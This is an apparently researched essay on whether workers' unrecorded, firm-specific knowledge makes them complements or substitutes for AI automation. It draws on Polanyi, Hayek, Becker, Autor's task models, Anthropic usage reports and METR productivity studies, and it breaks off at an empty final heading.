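# Workers' tacit business knowledge and AI automation: who gains and who loses

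## Tacit, codified and dispersed knowledge, and the question of who gains

Tacit business knowledge is the unrecorded knowledge workers have of their own firm's customers, systems, people and habits. It matters to labour economists because artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good deal of office work using whatever information people supply. Workers who hold this unrecorded knowledge may gain from this while others lose.

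Some of the information needed for a large customer's sales plan is in the customer database, such as past orders, prices, complaints and renewal dates. The rest is in the account managers' heads. They might know that the customer's head of purchasing never signs anything in December, or that an engineer without a senior title is the person whose opinion counts. The outline of this example comes from Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people and firms use its model, Claude. They reasoned that Claude will be less capable of doing the job without the account managers' knowledge.

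They hypothesised from such cases that, where complex tasks need information scattered across an organisation, workers with tacit knowledge of business operations "may stand to benefit as complements to sophisticated AI-powered automation". They add in their concluding remarks that if automation makes these workers more productive, demand and wages could rise for experienced workers even as entry-level workers face worse prospects.

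Both statements are conditional, and the data provide only limited evidence for them. Appel and colleagues compared the length of the text firms sent to Claude with the length of its replies, but did not observe wages or hiring. They also point out two possible explanations for the recent weakness of entry-level employment in occupations exposed to AI. AI may be doing the work beginners used to do, or it may be making experienced people so productive that firms want more of them. People with tacit knowledge gain only if the second explanation is correct.

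### Polanyi, Hayek and Becker

Economists take the idea of tacit knowledge from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot tell how we do it. His earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who can say that he knows how to ride but may not be able to explain how he keeps his balance.

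The article also explains why pressing people harder to say what they know does not help. People who attend to one thing rely on many particulars they are not attending to, and Polanyi argued that turning their whole attention to one of those particulars destroys its meaning. An account manager who senses that a customer is about to leave is attending to the customer's intentions. She relies on tone of voice, slow replies and perhaps who has stopped coming to meetings. If someone asks her to list the signs, she will give a partial list, and possibly a wrong one.

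Codified knowledge has been written down or otherwise recorded, so that others can teach, store and copy it. Much knowledge is neither codified nor tacit in Polanyi's sense, because the people who have it could state it but have not. The December rule is an example, since it fits in one sentence. A 2019 conference text from MIT's economics department, *tacit knowledge and future work debate*, quotes a dictionary that defines tacit knowledge as what one gets from personal experience rather than from teaching or books. The December rule is tacit by that definition, though not by Polanyi's. Appel and colleagues also use the word loosely, for whatever is in the account executives' minds. This loose usage obscures a difference that matters for who gains. A worker who states the December rule once has given it away for good, but cannot give away the feel for a departing customer by describing it.

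Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central economic planning on the ground that no single mind has all the facts an economy depends on. Different people hold incomplete pieces of this knowledge, which often contradict one another. Such dispersed knowledge need not be tacit. The shipper in one of his examples, who makes a living from half-empty tramp steamers, could tell anybody which ship has room. But these facts are numerous and change from day to day, and the statistics that reach a planner lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" and wrote that others can benefit from it only if they leave the decision to the person who has it or secure that person's active cooperation.

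Neither of them asked what the holder earns from such knowledge. Gary Becker's theory of training gives an answer. In *Investment in Human Capital* (1964), he sorted on-the-job training by where it is useful. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms. For example, a machinist trained by the army can use the same skills in a steel plant. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides the training than elsewhere, and Becker counted getting to know the organisation as specific training.

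In a competitive labour market workers pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn. Afterwards they collect the whole return, because any rival firm would pay them for the skill. For specific knowledge no rival will pay. If the firm bore the whole cost of specific training, it would lose its money each time a trained worker quit; if the worker bore it, he would lose his when the firm laid him off. So they share. Becker wrote the wage during training as

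W = MP′ − (1 − a)C

where MP′ is what the trainee could have produced without the training, C is the cost of the training, and a is the share of the later return that goes to the firm. Say a trainee could produce $4,000 a month and the training costs $1,000. If the training is completely general, a is zero and the wage is $3,000. If it is specific and the firm takes 60 per cent of the return, the firm also bears 60 per cent of the cost and the wage is $3,600. Once trained, the worker earns more than he could get elsewhere and less than he brings in.

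That limits the hypothesis. AI may raise the value of a worker's specific knowledge to the firm, but the worker will get only part of the increase, with no outside offer to raise that share. Becker found the extreme case in Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*. A head clerk knows the people and affairs of the business, and he can sometimes sell that knowledge to a rival at a high price. Sometimes it is worth nothing elsewhere, and then his leaving might cost the firm several times his salary, even though he could not get half that salary anywhere else. Marshall thought that bargaining set such a clerk's pay more or less arbitrarily. Becker replied that Marshall had ignored the effect of wages on quitting, which gives the firm a reason to pay more. The account manager has both kinds of knowledge. A competing supplier would pay for what she knows about the customer, but not for knowing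 how to get a discount past her own finance department.

### Polanyi's paradox and machine learning

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) brought Polanyi's ideas into the study of automation. In conventional programming, he explained, a programmer must understand every step of a task and then write the steps down. Programmers could do this early on for payroll and alphabetical lists, but not for breaking an egg on the rim of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph, because nobody could state the rules. Autor named this constraint Polanyi's paradox. He added that the tasks computers could not do generally became more valuable, because most work needs several inputs and making one cheaper does not remove the need for the others.

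Machine learning weakens the paradox because programmers no longer have to state the rules. In Autor's example, a programmer who defines a chair by its legs, arms, seat and back will exclude many chairs, and loosening the definition will let in tables. A learning program instead uses a large set of labelled pictures to estimate which features are statistically associated with the label "chair", then applies the result to new objects. In 2014 computer scientists disagreed about how far this approach would go. Some suspected that it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

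That suspicion has held up poorly where examples are plentiful. Language models write persuasive paragraphs, and *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites systems that match or exceed human baselines in language and vision. The part of the paradox that remains is that models need examples. The web holds millions of paragraphs and pictures of chairs, but a supplier and its largest customer may have negotiated only a dozen times, mostly by telephone. A model that has learned from other people's negotiations needs fewer examples from this one relationship, but it still needs some record of what happened.

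### Four reasons why an AI system may lack knowledge

An AI system working on the sales plan can lack knowledge for four different reasons, and better models help with some more than others.

When nobody can state the knowledge, better models help a great deal, as just described, but only where skilled practice leaves a record. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that distil workplace know-how from transcripts and even from tracking experts' eyes.

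In other cases, somebody could state the knowledge but has not. The December rule is in no file, and a model cannot work it out by reasoning alone. A better model can ask the account manager better questions, but the account manager still has to answer them. It can also sometimes infer the rule from other data, for instance by noticing from ten years of order dates that nothing closed in December. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's retail example, machine learning on Walmart's detailed sales data can reverse the advantage that a local shopkeeper once had in knowing customers' tastes. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because the firm can predict what customers will want without extracting the shopkeeper's knowledge.

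Some knowledge is recorded but scattered across several places or restricted. Models that can read more text and search more systems largely solve the problem of scattered records, provided somebody gives them access. Appel and colleagues contrast the sales plan with software, where a central repository lets Claude read or explore all the code before changing part of it. A more capable model does not overcome restrictions such as a privacy law, a confidentiality clause or an old system that admits no outside software. Dealing with those takes legal work or spending on data systems.

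Lastly, the account manager may prefer to keep quiet because the customer told her something in confidence, or because she suspects that the firm will need her less once it has her notes. Becker observed that nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person who has it, whereas anyone can use an invention that isn't protected by patent or secrecy. Her feel for the customer is such a skill. The December rule is more like the unprotected invention, because once she has told the firm, it can use the rule without asking her again. Better models do not remove the second reason for keeping quiet and may well strengthen it, because the more an AI system can do with a fact, the more its holder gives up by stating it. Firms can try to obtain what she knows without her cooperation by routinely recording calls and messages.

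How well tacit business knowledge protects a worker depends heavily on why the AI lacks it. A worker valued for remembering which of six systems holds the right figure is already in a weak position, but one who reads people well in meetings that nobody records is in a much stronger one. The text lengths that Appel and colleagues measured cannot distinguish between these workers, because a prompt doesn't show why a fact is missing from it.

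### Complements, substitutes and exposure

Suppose a sales plan is worth $900 to the firm. An analyst spends six hours gathering figures and drafting, at $50 an hour, and the account manager spends four hours on the plan. After paying the analyst $300, the firm has $600 left, so it could pay the account manager up to $150 an hour without losing money. If an AI system does the analyst's work for $30 instead, the firm has $870 left and could pay the account manager up to $217.50 an hour.

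Her time is a complement to the AI, meaning that it becomes more valuable when AI becomes cheaper or more plentiful. The analyst's time is a substitute for the AI, so it becomes less valuable. No firm will pay more than $30 for his six hours of work, or $5 an hour.

The $217.50 is a ceiling, and her wage may be lower. Autor named three things that decide whether workers gain from automation, all of which apply here. First, she has to supply the part of the work that the machine makes more valuable. A builder who can handle a shovel but not an excavator generally sees his wages fall. Second, demand has to hold up. If the firm soon has nearly all the plans it can use and the next one is worth only $630, her ceiling falls back to $150. Third, her contribution has to be scarce. If twenty colleagues know the customer as well as she does, competition from them will hold down her pay.

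In the example, AI automates the analyst's task by doing it in his place. If he had instead used AI to finish the task in three hours, AI would have augmented his work. AI exposure measures how far an occupation's tasks or abilities overlap with what AI can do. Counted in hours, a job that consists of writing such plans is 60 per cent exposed, whether AI automates or augments those six hours. Exposure therefore identifies the jobs that AI could change, but it doesn't measure whether the worker gains. A person who does all ten hours herself is 60 per cent exposed and may still gain substantially.

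Anthropic's figures use "automation" and "augmentation" more narrowly, to describe the pattern of an exchange. Appel and colleagues counted an exchange as automation when the user gave Claude a task to complete, with or without feedback along the way. They counted it as augmentation when the user was learning, working through a task with Claude, or asking for comments on finished work. In business use through the API, which lets a firm's own software call the model, 77 per cent of transcripts showed automation and 12 per cent augmentation. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that automation still dominated API use, while augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations on its chat site, Claude.ai. These figures don't show what happened to the worker. If an account manager has Claude write a whole draft and spends the afternoon with her customer, the exchange still counts as automation.

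The workers whom AI complements also don't have to be the most experienced. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argued that AI can support decisions and so help more workers with useful knowledge take on some tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. He presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. If it happened, the experts' long experience would be less scarce, and some of the gains would go to people in less elite jobs.

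### Age, years of work, years in the firm and tacit knowledge

Appel and colleagues move from workers with tacit organisational knowledge to "more experienced workers" within a single sentence. The step is natural but risky, because the two groups can differ. Three hypothetical employees of the supplier show how. A woman of 52 joined last month after 25 years of selling elsewhere, so she can read customers in general but knows nothing about this one. A man of 29 has handled the account for six years and knows the December rule and much else. A third employee has worked for the firm for twenty years, all of them in the warehouse, and has never met the customer. The hypothesis implies that the 29-year-old gains most from AI on this account, but a study that sorted workers by age would place him among the young, the group predicted to lose.

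Years of work measure how long a worker has had to build general skills, and years in the firm measure how long he has had to build firm-specific knowledge, but neither measures what he learned. He can take general skills to another employer, while specific knowledge loses its value when he leaves. Specific knowledge also loses value while he stays, because circumstances change. Hayek insisted that economic problems arise only because of such change. A rule that a worker learned for dealing with a customer may be worthless a week after the customer appoints a new head of purchasing.

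Workers gain firm-specific knowledge through long service, and that knowledge also makes them more likely to stay. In Becker's theory, workers with much firm-specific training have less reason to quit and their firms have less reason to lay them off, so the people who remain after fifteen years are a selected group. If they keep their jobs when AI arrives, this existing reluctance to waste training may be the reason, even if AI has not increased demand for what they know.

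Pay data are also hard to interpret. Economists often use the return to experience, the percentage rise in pay associated with one more year of work, or the experience premium, the percentage gap between experienced and entry-level pay in an occupation. Becker showed that pay rises with age wherever trainees accept low wages early and collect the return later. This holds even for skills learned from a manual. A growing premium is therefore weak evidence that tacit knowledge has become more valuable, unless something else in the data shows who holds that knowledge. Beginners sometimes do. For example, a support assistant eight months into her first job may be the only person who knows why a particular customer's invoices keep failing.

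## Why complex tasks need information that AI often lacks

Unrecorded knowledge can complement AI only if firms get less from AI without that knowledge. Appel and colleagues looked for signs of this in a random sample of one million transcripts from August 2025, which show what business customers sent to Claude through the API and how it replied. The customers in the sample account for roughly half of Anthropic's API use.

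### One million transcripts and an elasticity of 0.38

They matched each transcript to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. For each of about 2,050 tasks they averaged the length of the input, which includes instructions, files and data, and the length of Claude's output. They measured both in tokens, the word fragments by which Anthropic charges. Dividing by the average over all tasks gave an index, so a task with an input index of 1.5 had inputs 50 per cent longer than usual. Then they took logarithms and fitted a straight line through the tasks:

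ln(output) = a + 0.38 × ln(input)

The 0.38 is an elasticity. A task whose inputs were 1 per cent longer had outputs that were on average 0.38 per cent longer.

If this is a production relation, with context as the input and finished work as the output, then doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^0.38, or about 1.3. Doubling the output takes 2^(1/0.38), or about 6.2, times the input. A firm that sends 10,000 words and gets back 1,000 would have to send 62,000 to get back 2,000. Appel and colleagues concluded that "complex tasks require disproportionately more context", and that access to information might limit complex uses more than the models' abilities do.

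The figure of 6.2 depends on the direction of the regression. The line predicts output from input, and it accounts for only 29 per cent of the variation between tasks. To find out how much input goes with a longer output, one should predict input from output instead. In a simple regression the two slopes multiply to the share of variation explained, so the second slope is 0.294/0.382, or 0.77. With that slope, tasks with twice the output had about 1.7 times the input, which is less than proportional. Both numbers come from the same data, but the larger one is right only if input length causes output length and nothing else that affects the output also varies with the input. The word "disproportionately" therefore depends on a causal assumption that the correlation can't establish.

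Appel and colleagues give a reason for the assumption. Customers pay for every input and output token, which encourages them to send only as much context as they need. But they also found that customers respond weakly to price. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1 per cent more had 0.29 per cent less use, so a 10 per cent price cut would raise use by about 3 per cent. Without controls for other differences between tasks, the more expensive tasks were used more. Computing tasks cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks and still dominated use. Appel and colleagues call the price estimate preliminary, but if it is roughly right, customers have little reason to trim their inputs, and some long inputs are probably padded.

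The weak price response also slightly supports the hypothesis. If firms hardly care about the fee for reading more text but still leave information out, the likely obstacle is the work of gathering it.

### What the length of a text leaves out

Output length is a rough proxy for complexity. Appel and colleagues chose it after giving Claude some tasks with short, medium and long outputs and asking it to summarize each group. Claude associated longer outputs with more complex work. However, education tasks had longer outputs than computing tasks, and a lesson plan can easily be longer than the fix for a subtle software bug. Checking a 200-page contract for a clause that voids the insurance requires a very long input but produces a one-line answer.

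Input length is also a poor measure of what a firm knows. Some transcripts come from the middle of a longer session, when the input can include much of the earlier exchange. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that long inputs can also make a model worse at using the information in them. That would lower the elasticity even if the input contained every relevant fact. Developers can work on this weakness, so an elasticity from August 2025 may not describe the models of late 2026.

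The most serious problem is selection, because the transcripts cover only work that firms handed over. They can omit or obscure the cases that the hypothesis is about. If a supplier expects a sales plan to be useless unless the account manager contributes, it may never ask Claude for one, and the case is missing from the data. If it instead sends only the customer database, the case appears as a short input with a reply of ordinary length, and nobody records that the plan was bad.

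Software shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Computing tasks made up 44 per cent of the API traffic. Unlike sales strategy, code has its context in one place, and a computer can check automatically whether it works. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, notes that such checks have driven gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The usage shares don't show whether firms use AI for software because the context is at hand or because the models are better at it.

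### Success rates, with and without a person in the conversation

A missing fact does more damage when nobody is there to supply it, as is usually the case on the API. Automation was the more common pattern in 97 per cent of tasks there, against 47 per cent on Claude.ai. A person in a chat can see that the draft schedules a signature for December and object, but a firm that builds Claude into its own software has to decide beforehand which records go into the prompt.

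For its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude use transcripts from November 2025 to estimate whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person alone. On the API, the success rate fell from around 60 per cent for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45 per cent for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50 per cent at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the success rate fell more slowly. The fitted line there would cross 50 per cent at about 19 hours, but only if extended beyond most of the data.

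Anthropic suggests that conversation breaks a long task into steps and lets users correct the AI along the way. Users probably also supply facts as they go, as one would expect if missing context were a large part of the problem. But people bring different tasks to the two products, and they tend to avoid tasks they expect AI to fail at. Some users may also be better at working with AI, and Anthropic (2026) suggested in its March report that they may acquire this skill through practice. Finally, Claude judged success from the text of the exchange, so its ratings could not account for later outcomes, such as whether the customer signed.

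The amount of schooling a task required mattered much less. Claude's estimates implied that a person with AI finished nine times as fast as a person alone when a prompt took 12 years of schooling to understand, and twelve times as fast when it took 16. The success rate was 70 per cent on tasks below high-school level and 66 per cent at college level, and Anthropic found that harder tasks still gained more after allowing for failures. The small drop suggests that difficulty by itself was no great obstacle, even in 2025, for tasks that relied on textbook knowledge. A question about statistical power, for example, may take a degree to understand but need nothing from the firm's files. However, allowing for failures cut the estimated gain in US labour productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 based on Claude.ai use and 1.0 based on API use.

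In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations about the tasks of high-paid and low-paid occupations. In the top third by wage, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the bottom third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. This fits the idea that valuable work needs more from the person. But some of the back-and-forth must come from how people choose to work. In the same report, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article went through 13 rounds in chat and in Cowork, another Anthropic product. For similar requests in Claude Code, where people delegate more, the median session had a single human prompt.

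### What experienced users said

Anthropic's most direct evidence on tacit knowledge also comes from the June report. Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 respondents to their usage. People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Anthropic thinks this may be because experienced workers have accumulated "tacit or context-specific expertise" that AI has difficulty imitating.

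It supports this with answers to a follow-up question about which tasks AI would never be able to do, and why. Respondents most often said that AI lacks the judgement, contextual awareness and situational reasoning the work requires. They also mentioned building trust and managing people, and those with 15 years or more were more likely to do so.

Experienced people may well be right about this, but the survey cannot establish it. Years of work experience are not the same as years at the firm, and senior people do different tasks from juniors. The answers also don't separate judgement from context, even though a better model could have better judgement and still lack information about the firm. Experienced respondents and beginners also expected about the same increase over the next 12 months in the share of their work that AI could do.

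### Tests with more and less information

A cleaner test would give the same model the same task twice, once with the relevant information and once without. OpenAI came close with GDPval, a set of work tasks written by experienced professionals from 44 occupations, each with its reference files. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) cut the prompts to less than half their length and tried them on GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. The shorter prompts omitted details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format the result should take. The model did worse, partly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

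Withholding information reduces performance. But the GDPval experiment withheld instructions, many of which a good newcomer could have worked out from the files, whereas nobody could work out the December rule from a price list. The experiment therefore tests how well a model handles a vague request, which depends more on judgement than on local knowledge.

Other workplace tests show how often models fail when they do have the information. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes one in which MIT researchers wrote test cases for thousands of text-based job tasks and gave them to 40 language models. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning usable without edits. Depending on the job category, between 47 and 73 per cent of the answers were good enough. Because the researchers wrote the cases, the other answers can hardly have failed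 for lack of knowledge about a particular firm.

Whole projects are harder for AI agents. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared agents' work with a paid professional's work on the same project. The best agent matched or beat the professional in 2.5 per cent of projects when the benchmark came out, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so the improvement didn't come from the model alone. But the success rate rose about sixfold on the same projects, which suggests that a lack of ability was a large part of the original problem.

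The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, which are closer to the sales plan. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Employees may do better because they are more skilled or because they know how Epoch does things. Repeating the tasks after giving the models a colleague's notes would help distinguish these explanations.

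### Programmers who know their own code

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) gives evidence of how much local knowledge helps people. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in the code of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. This difference is very large, but it comes from only a few problems. Much of what the maintainers knew was also in the code, where a newcomer could find it slowly and a model can find it quickly, so the ratio overstates the value of the knowledge that nobody had written down.

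METR's best-known experiment tested whether AI helps people who already have such knowledge. Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. For each of 246 real tasks, they decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. One likely reason for the slowdown was that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well.

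This result is now out of date, since the tools dated from early 2025 and METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, pointed the other way. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, though neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made the speed-up look too small. The first trial did identify a group whose local knowledge made them hard to help, but it does not support the idea that such people gain most from AI, on which the hypothesis depends.

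### Judgement or local information?

Late-2026 models do much longer tasks. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic noted in its January report that the horizon on METR's software tasks was about two hours for Sonnet 4.5 and five hours for Opus 4.5, both of which are its models from late 2025. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart and added tasks that would take people far longer, and according to Newsroom America some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. However,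 a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These hours are for people new to the task. If contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the system, a task measured at 20 hours would take someone with that knowledge about one to four hours. That is still substantial work, but a firm deciding whether to replace an experienced employee should use the one-to-four-hour estimate.

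*Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Most of the improvement probably came from more capable systems. OpenAI's staff may have become better at briefing agents, but they are unlikely to have written down twice as much of what they knew in seven months. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Unwritten reasons for how the serving system works could contribute to that gap, but the code could also simply be harder to write.

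In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Choosing a promising experiment seems to rely on tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since good researchers do it better than they can explain it. But that may not protect the skill from automation for long, because experiments leave records of what people tried and what happened, and a model could learn from those records without anyone stating the rules.

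Poor judgement still limits AI on some tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Everything needed to score an argument is on the page, so missing local information is unlikely to explain the gap. Models also designed evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful. That failure could be due to either poor judgement or missing information about what METR needed.

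Better models have removed many failures without any change in the information they were given. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people doing the same programming task with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using Opus 4.6 did in eight. Results like this count against the suggestion that missing information already limited AI more than lack of ability did in 2025, at least for research and programming.

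None of these tests includes a task that depends on a fact only one employee knows. On such a task, a better model with the same files would still schedule the signature for December, unless it could infer the rule from old orders. Missing local information is therefore likely to account for a growing share of failures, even as the total falls. How much the account manager gains from this depends on how often the facts change. A model with good judgement could work out which five questions to ask her and get the answers in ten minutes. The firm would then need very little more of her time if the answers stayed true for years, but it would have to keep asking her if the customer reorganised every few months.

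## How automating part of a job changes the pay for the rest

Once AI writes the drafts, the firm will be paying the account manager for a different job, even if it still needs what she knows. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Hers might be drafting sales plans, updating the customer database, visiting customers and arguing with the finance department about discounts. When AI takes over the drafting, she spends more time on the other tasks and gets more of them done, which tends to raise her pay. But the change also affects who else could do the job. If drafting was the hardest part, the firm can now hire someone who writes badly but gets on with customers. If it was the easiest, the remaining work is harder on average, and someone whose strength was writing tidy drafts has less to offer.

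### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) base a theory of automation on this change in who qualifies. They rank tasks by the expertise required and assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones. Workers in an occupation have to do every task that machines don't, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter. Automating the easier tasks lets experts produce more and earn more. Automating the hardest ones lets people without that expertise enter, and their competition lowers pay.

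The theory has to explain why firms don't give an expert's easy tasks to lower-paid workers. One reason is that these tasks can require unrecorded knowledge that only the expert has. Autor and Thompson's example is a business traveller who files her own expense claims because only she knows why she spent the money.

Their main case is two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Pay is per hour, adjusted for inflation.

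| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Change | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Both groups had done much routine, rule-based work, so a count of automatable tasks would have predicted similar outcomes for them. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with complex reconciliations and problem-solving. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left inventory workers with mostly counting and stocking.

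They tested the rule on 303 American occupations. Using official job descriptions, they counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to one field, such as "conduit" for electricians. When an occupation's tasks became more expert by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 per cent relative to other occupations. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 per cent less employment over a decade.

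A stricter test used 1977 task lists to predict how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Relative pay later rose in occupations where expertise was predicted to increase and fell where it was predicted to decrease. This makes it unlikely that pay changed first and the job descriptions followed.

But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If three clerks earn $10, $13 and $16 an hour and the lowest-paid one loses his job, the average rises from $13 to $14.50. Autor and Thompson think both the mix of workers and the pay of those who stayed changed, but their estimates were too imprecise to separate the two.

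Autor and Thompson's measure also misses most tacit business knowledge, because knowledge like the December rule can be written down without rare words. Among managers and executives, occupations that scored higher on expertise tended to pay less, which they attribute to vague descriptions such as "prepare plans". Managers probably depend more than most people on knowing their own organisation, so the findings apply to the account manager only by analogy.

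### Document review at two stages of a legal career

The same task can be the hard part of one job and the easy part of another. Autor and Thompson mention basic coding, which is undemanding for a senior software engineer but specialised for a junior one. Another example is document review in law firms, which means reading thousands of emails and contracts to find the few that matter to a case. This may be the most expert work a first-year lawyer does, and she spends the rest of her week formatting, filing and scheduling. A senior lawyer also reviews documents, but clients pay him mainly for advice on whether to settle.

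If AI does the review, the rule predicts that the senior lawyer will spend more time on advice and earn more. Someone without a law degree could do the new lawyer's remaining work, so her pay falls or the firm stops hiring for the post. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, reaches a similar result with a model in which the boundaries between jobs can move and the top job can survive while the less expert job that included the automated task disappears.

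Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, quote a more hopeful view from a Financial Times article, in which junior associates freed from document review deal with clients and do more sophisticated legal work. This is possible, but it means the firm has added harder tasks to the job as well as removing one. In Autor and Thompson's data, adding expert tasks also went with higher pay. The new lawyer benefits only if she can already do the harder work or the firm is willing to teach her. Occupational statistics would obscure the result either way, because they count both people as lawyers.

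WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* reports that workers seem to give AI the easier parts of their jobs, based on a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 US citizens. It adds that people who saw AI as a complement to their work were putting in more effort than before. But a task that is easy for a senior employee may have been most of a junior colleague's job.

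### Winners and losers in the same occupation

Autor and Thompson rank everyone on a single scale, so their model can't represent workers who are good at different things. Freund and Mann give each worker a separate skill for each kind of task, and workers choose occupations partly by where their own mix of skills pays best. Workers in each occupation divide their time among tasks in fixed proportions. When machines take over a task, workers spread the freed time over the remaining tasks in proportion to the time each already took. If the automated task took 20 per cent of the time, another task that took 40 per cent now takes 50.

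For someone who stays in the occupation, the expected change in pay is

change in log wage = change for the whole occupation + s × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the automated task)

where s is the share of working time that the automated task took up, and the average gives more weight to tasks that take more time. The change for the whole occupation includes the gain from productive machines, the loss from labour doing less of the work, and any change in the price of what the occupation produces.

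For example, two clerks with the same job title might each spend 40 per cent of their time on records and 60 per cent on customers, so they are equally exposed to AI that takes over the records. The model measures skill in logs, so a skill of 0.5 means about 65 per cent more output than a skill of zero. The first clerk has a skill of 0.5 for records and 0.1 for customers. When AI takes over the records, the last term is 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.16, which lowers her wage by about 15 per cent. The second clerk has 0.1 for records and 0.5 for customers, so the term is 0.16, which raises her wage by about 17 per cent.

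Nobody observes these skills directly, so they are hard to estimate. Freund and Mann explain their method in *Job Transformation* (August 2025 version) using the example of economists and software engineers. Both write code, but economists also write prose. If someone has worked in both occupations, her pay as an engineer shows how well she codes, and her pay as an economist then shows how well she writes. If someone has worked only as an economist, that choice suggests she doesn't code well enough to prefer engineering.

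To apply this to the whole labour market, they sorted about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET into 38 kinds of task and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. They then looked for the distribution of skills that best explained the jobs and wages of people in a long-running US survey that began in 1979.

*How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026) presents a simulation in which AI completely automates "processing and analyzing records". Workers who were best at records left jobs such as financial clerk for their next-best occupation and took large wage losses. Colleagues who were better at customer service or coordination stayed and gained. The largest gains went to people who moved in from other occupations, having previously stayed out because they were poor at records. Because so many people moved, average pay in the most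 exposed occupations rose even though exposure tended to hurt the people who already worked there.

In the June 2026 version, AI automates part of many tasks and prices adjust. On average, people who started in moderately exposed occupations gain and those who started in highly exposed ones lose. People who stay in highly exposed occupations have both the biggest gains and the biggest losses. Some of those who lose stay because AI has lowered what they could earn in the jobs they might move to. The return to social skills rises and that to analytical skills falls, and low earners do slightly better than high earners.

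This is encouraging for an account manager whose strength is dealing with people, but the model leaves out knowledge that is useful in only one firm. It assumes that competition forces firms to pay workers the full value of what they add. If no rival would pay for what she knows, she shares the gain with her firm, as in Becker's theory, and gets less than the model predicts. The model also assumes that skills never change. Its results are projections of what would happen if AI automated certain tasks, and testing them requires data on actual pay, such as those in the Dallas Fed's wage study.

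### Tasks that AI makes easier

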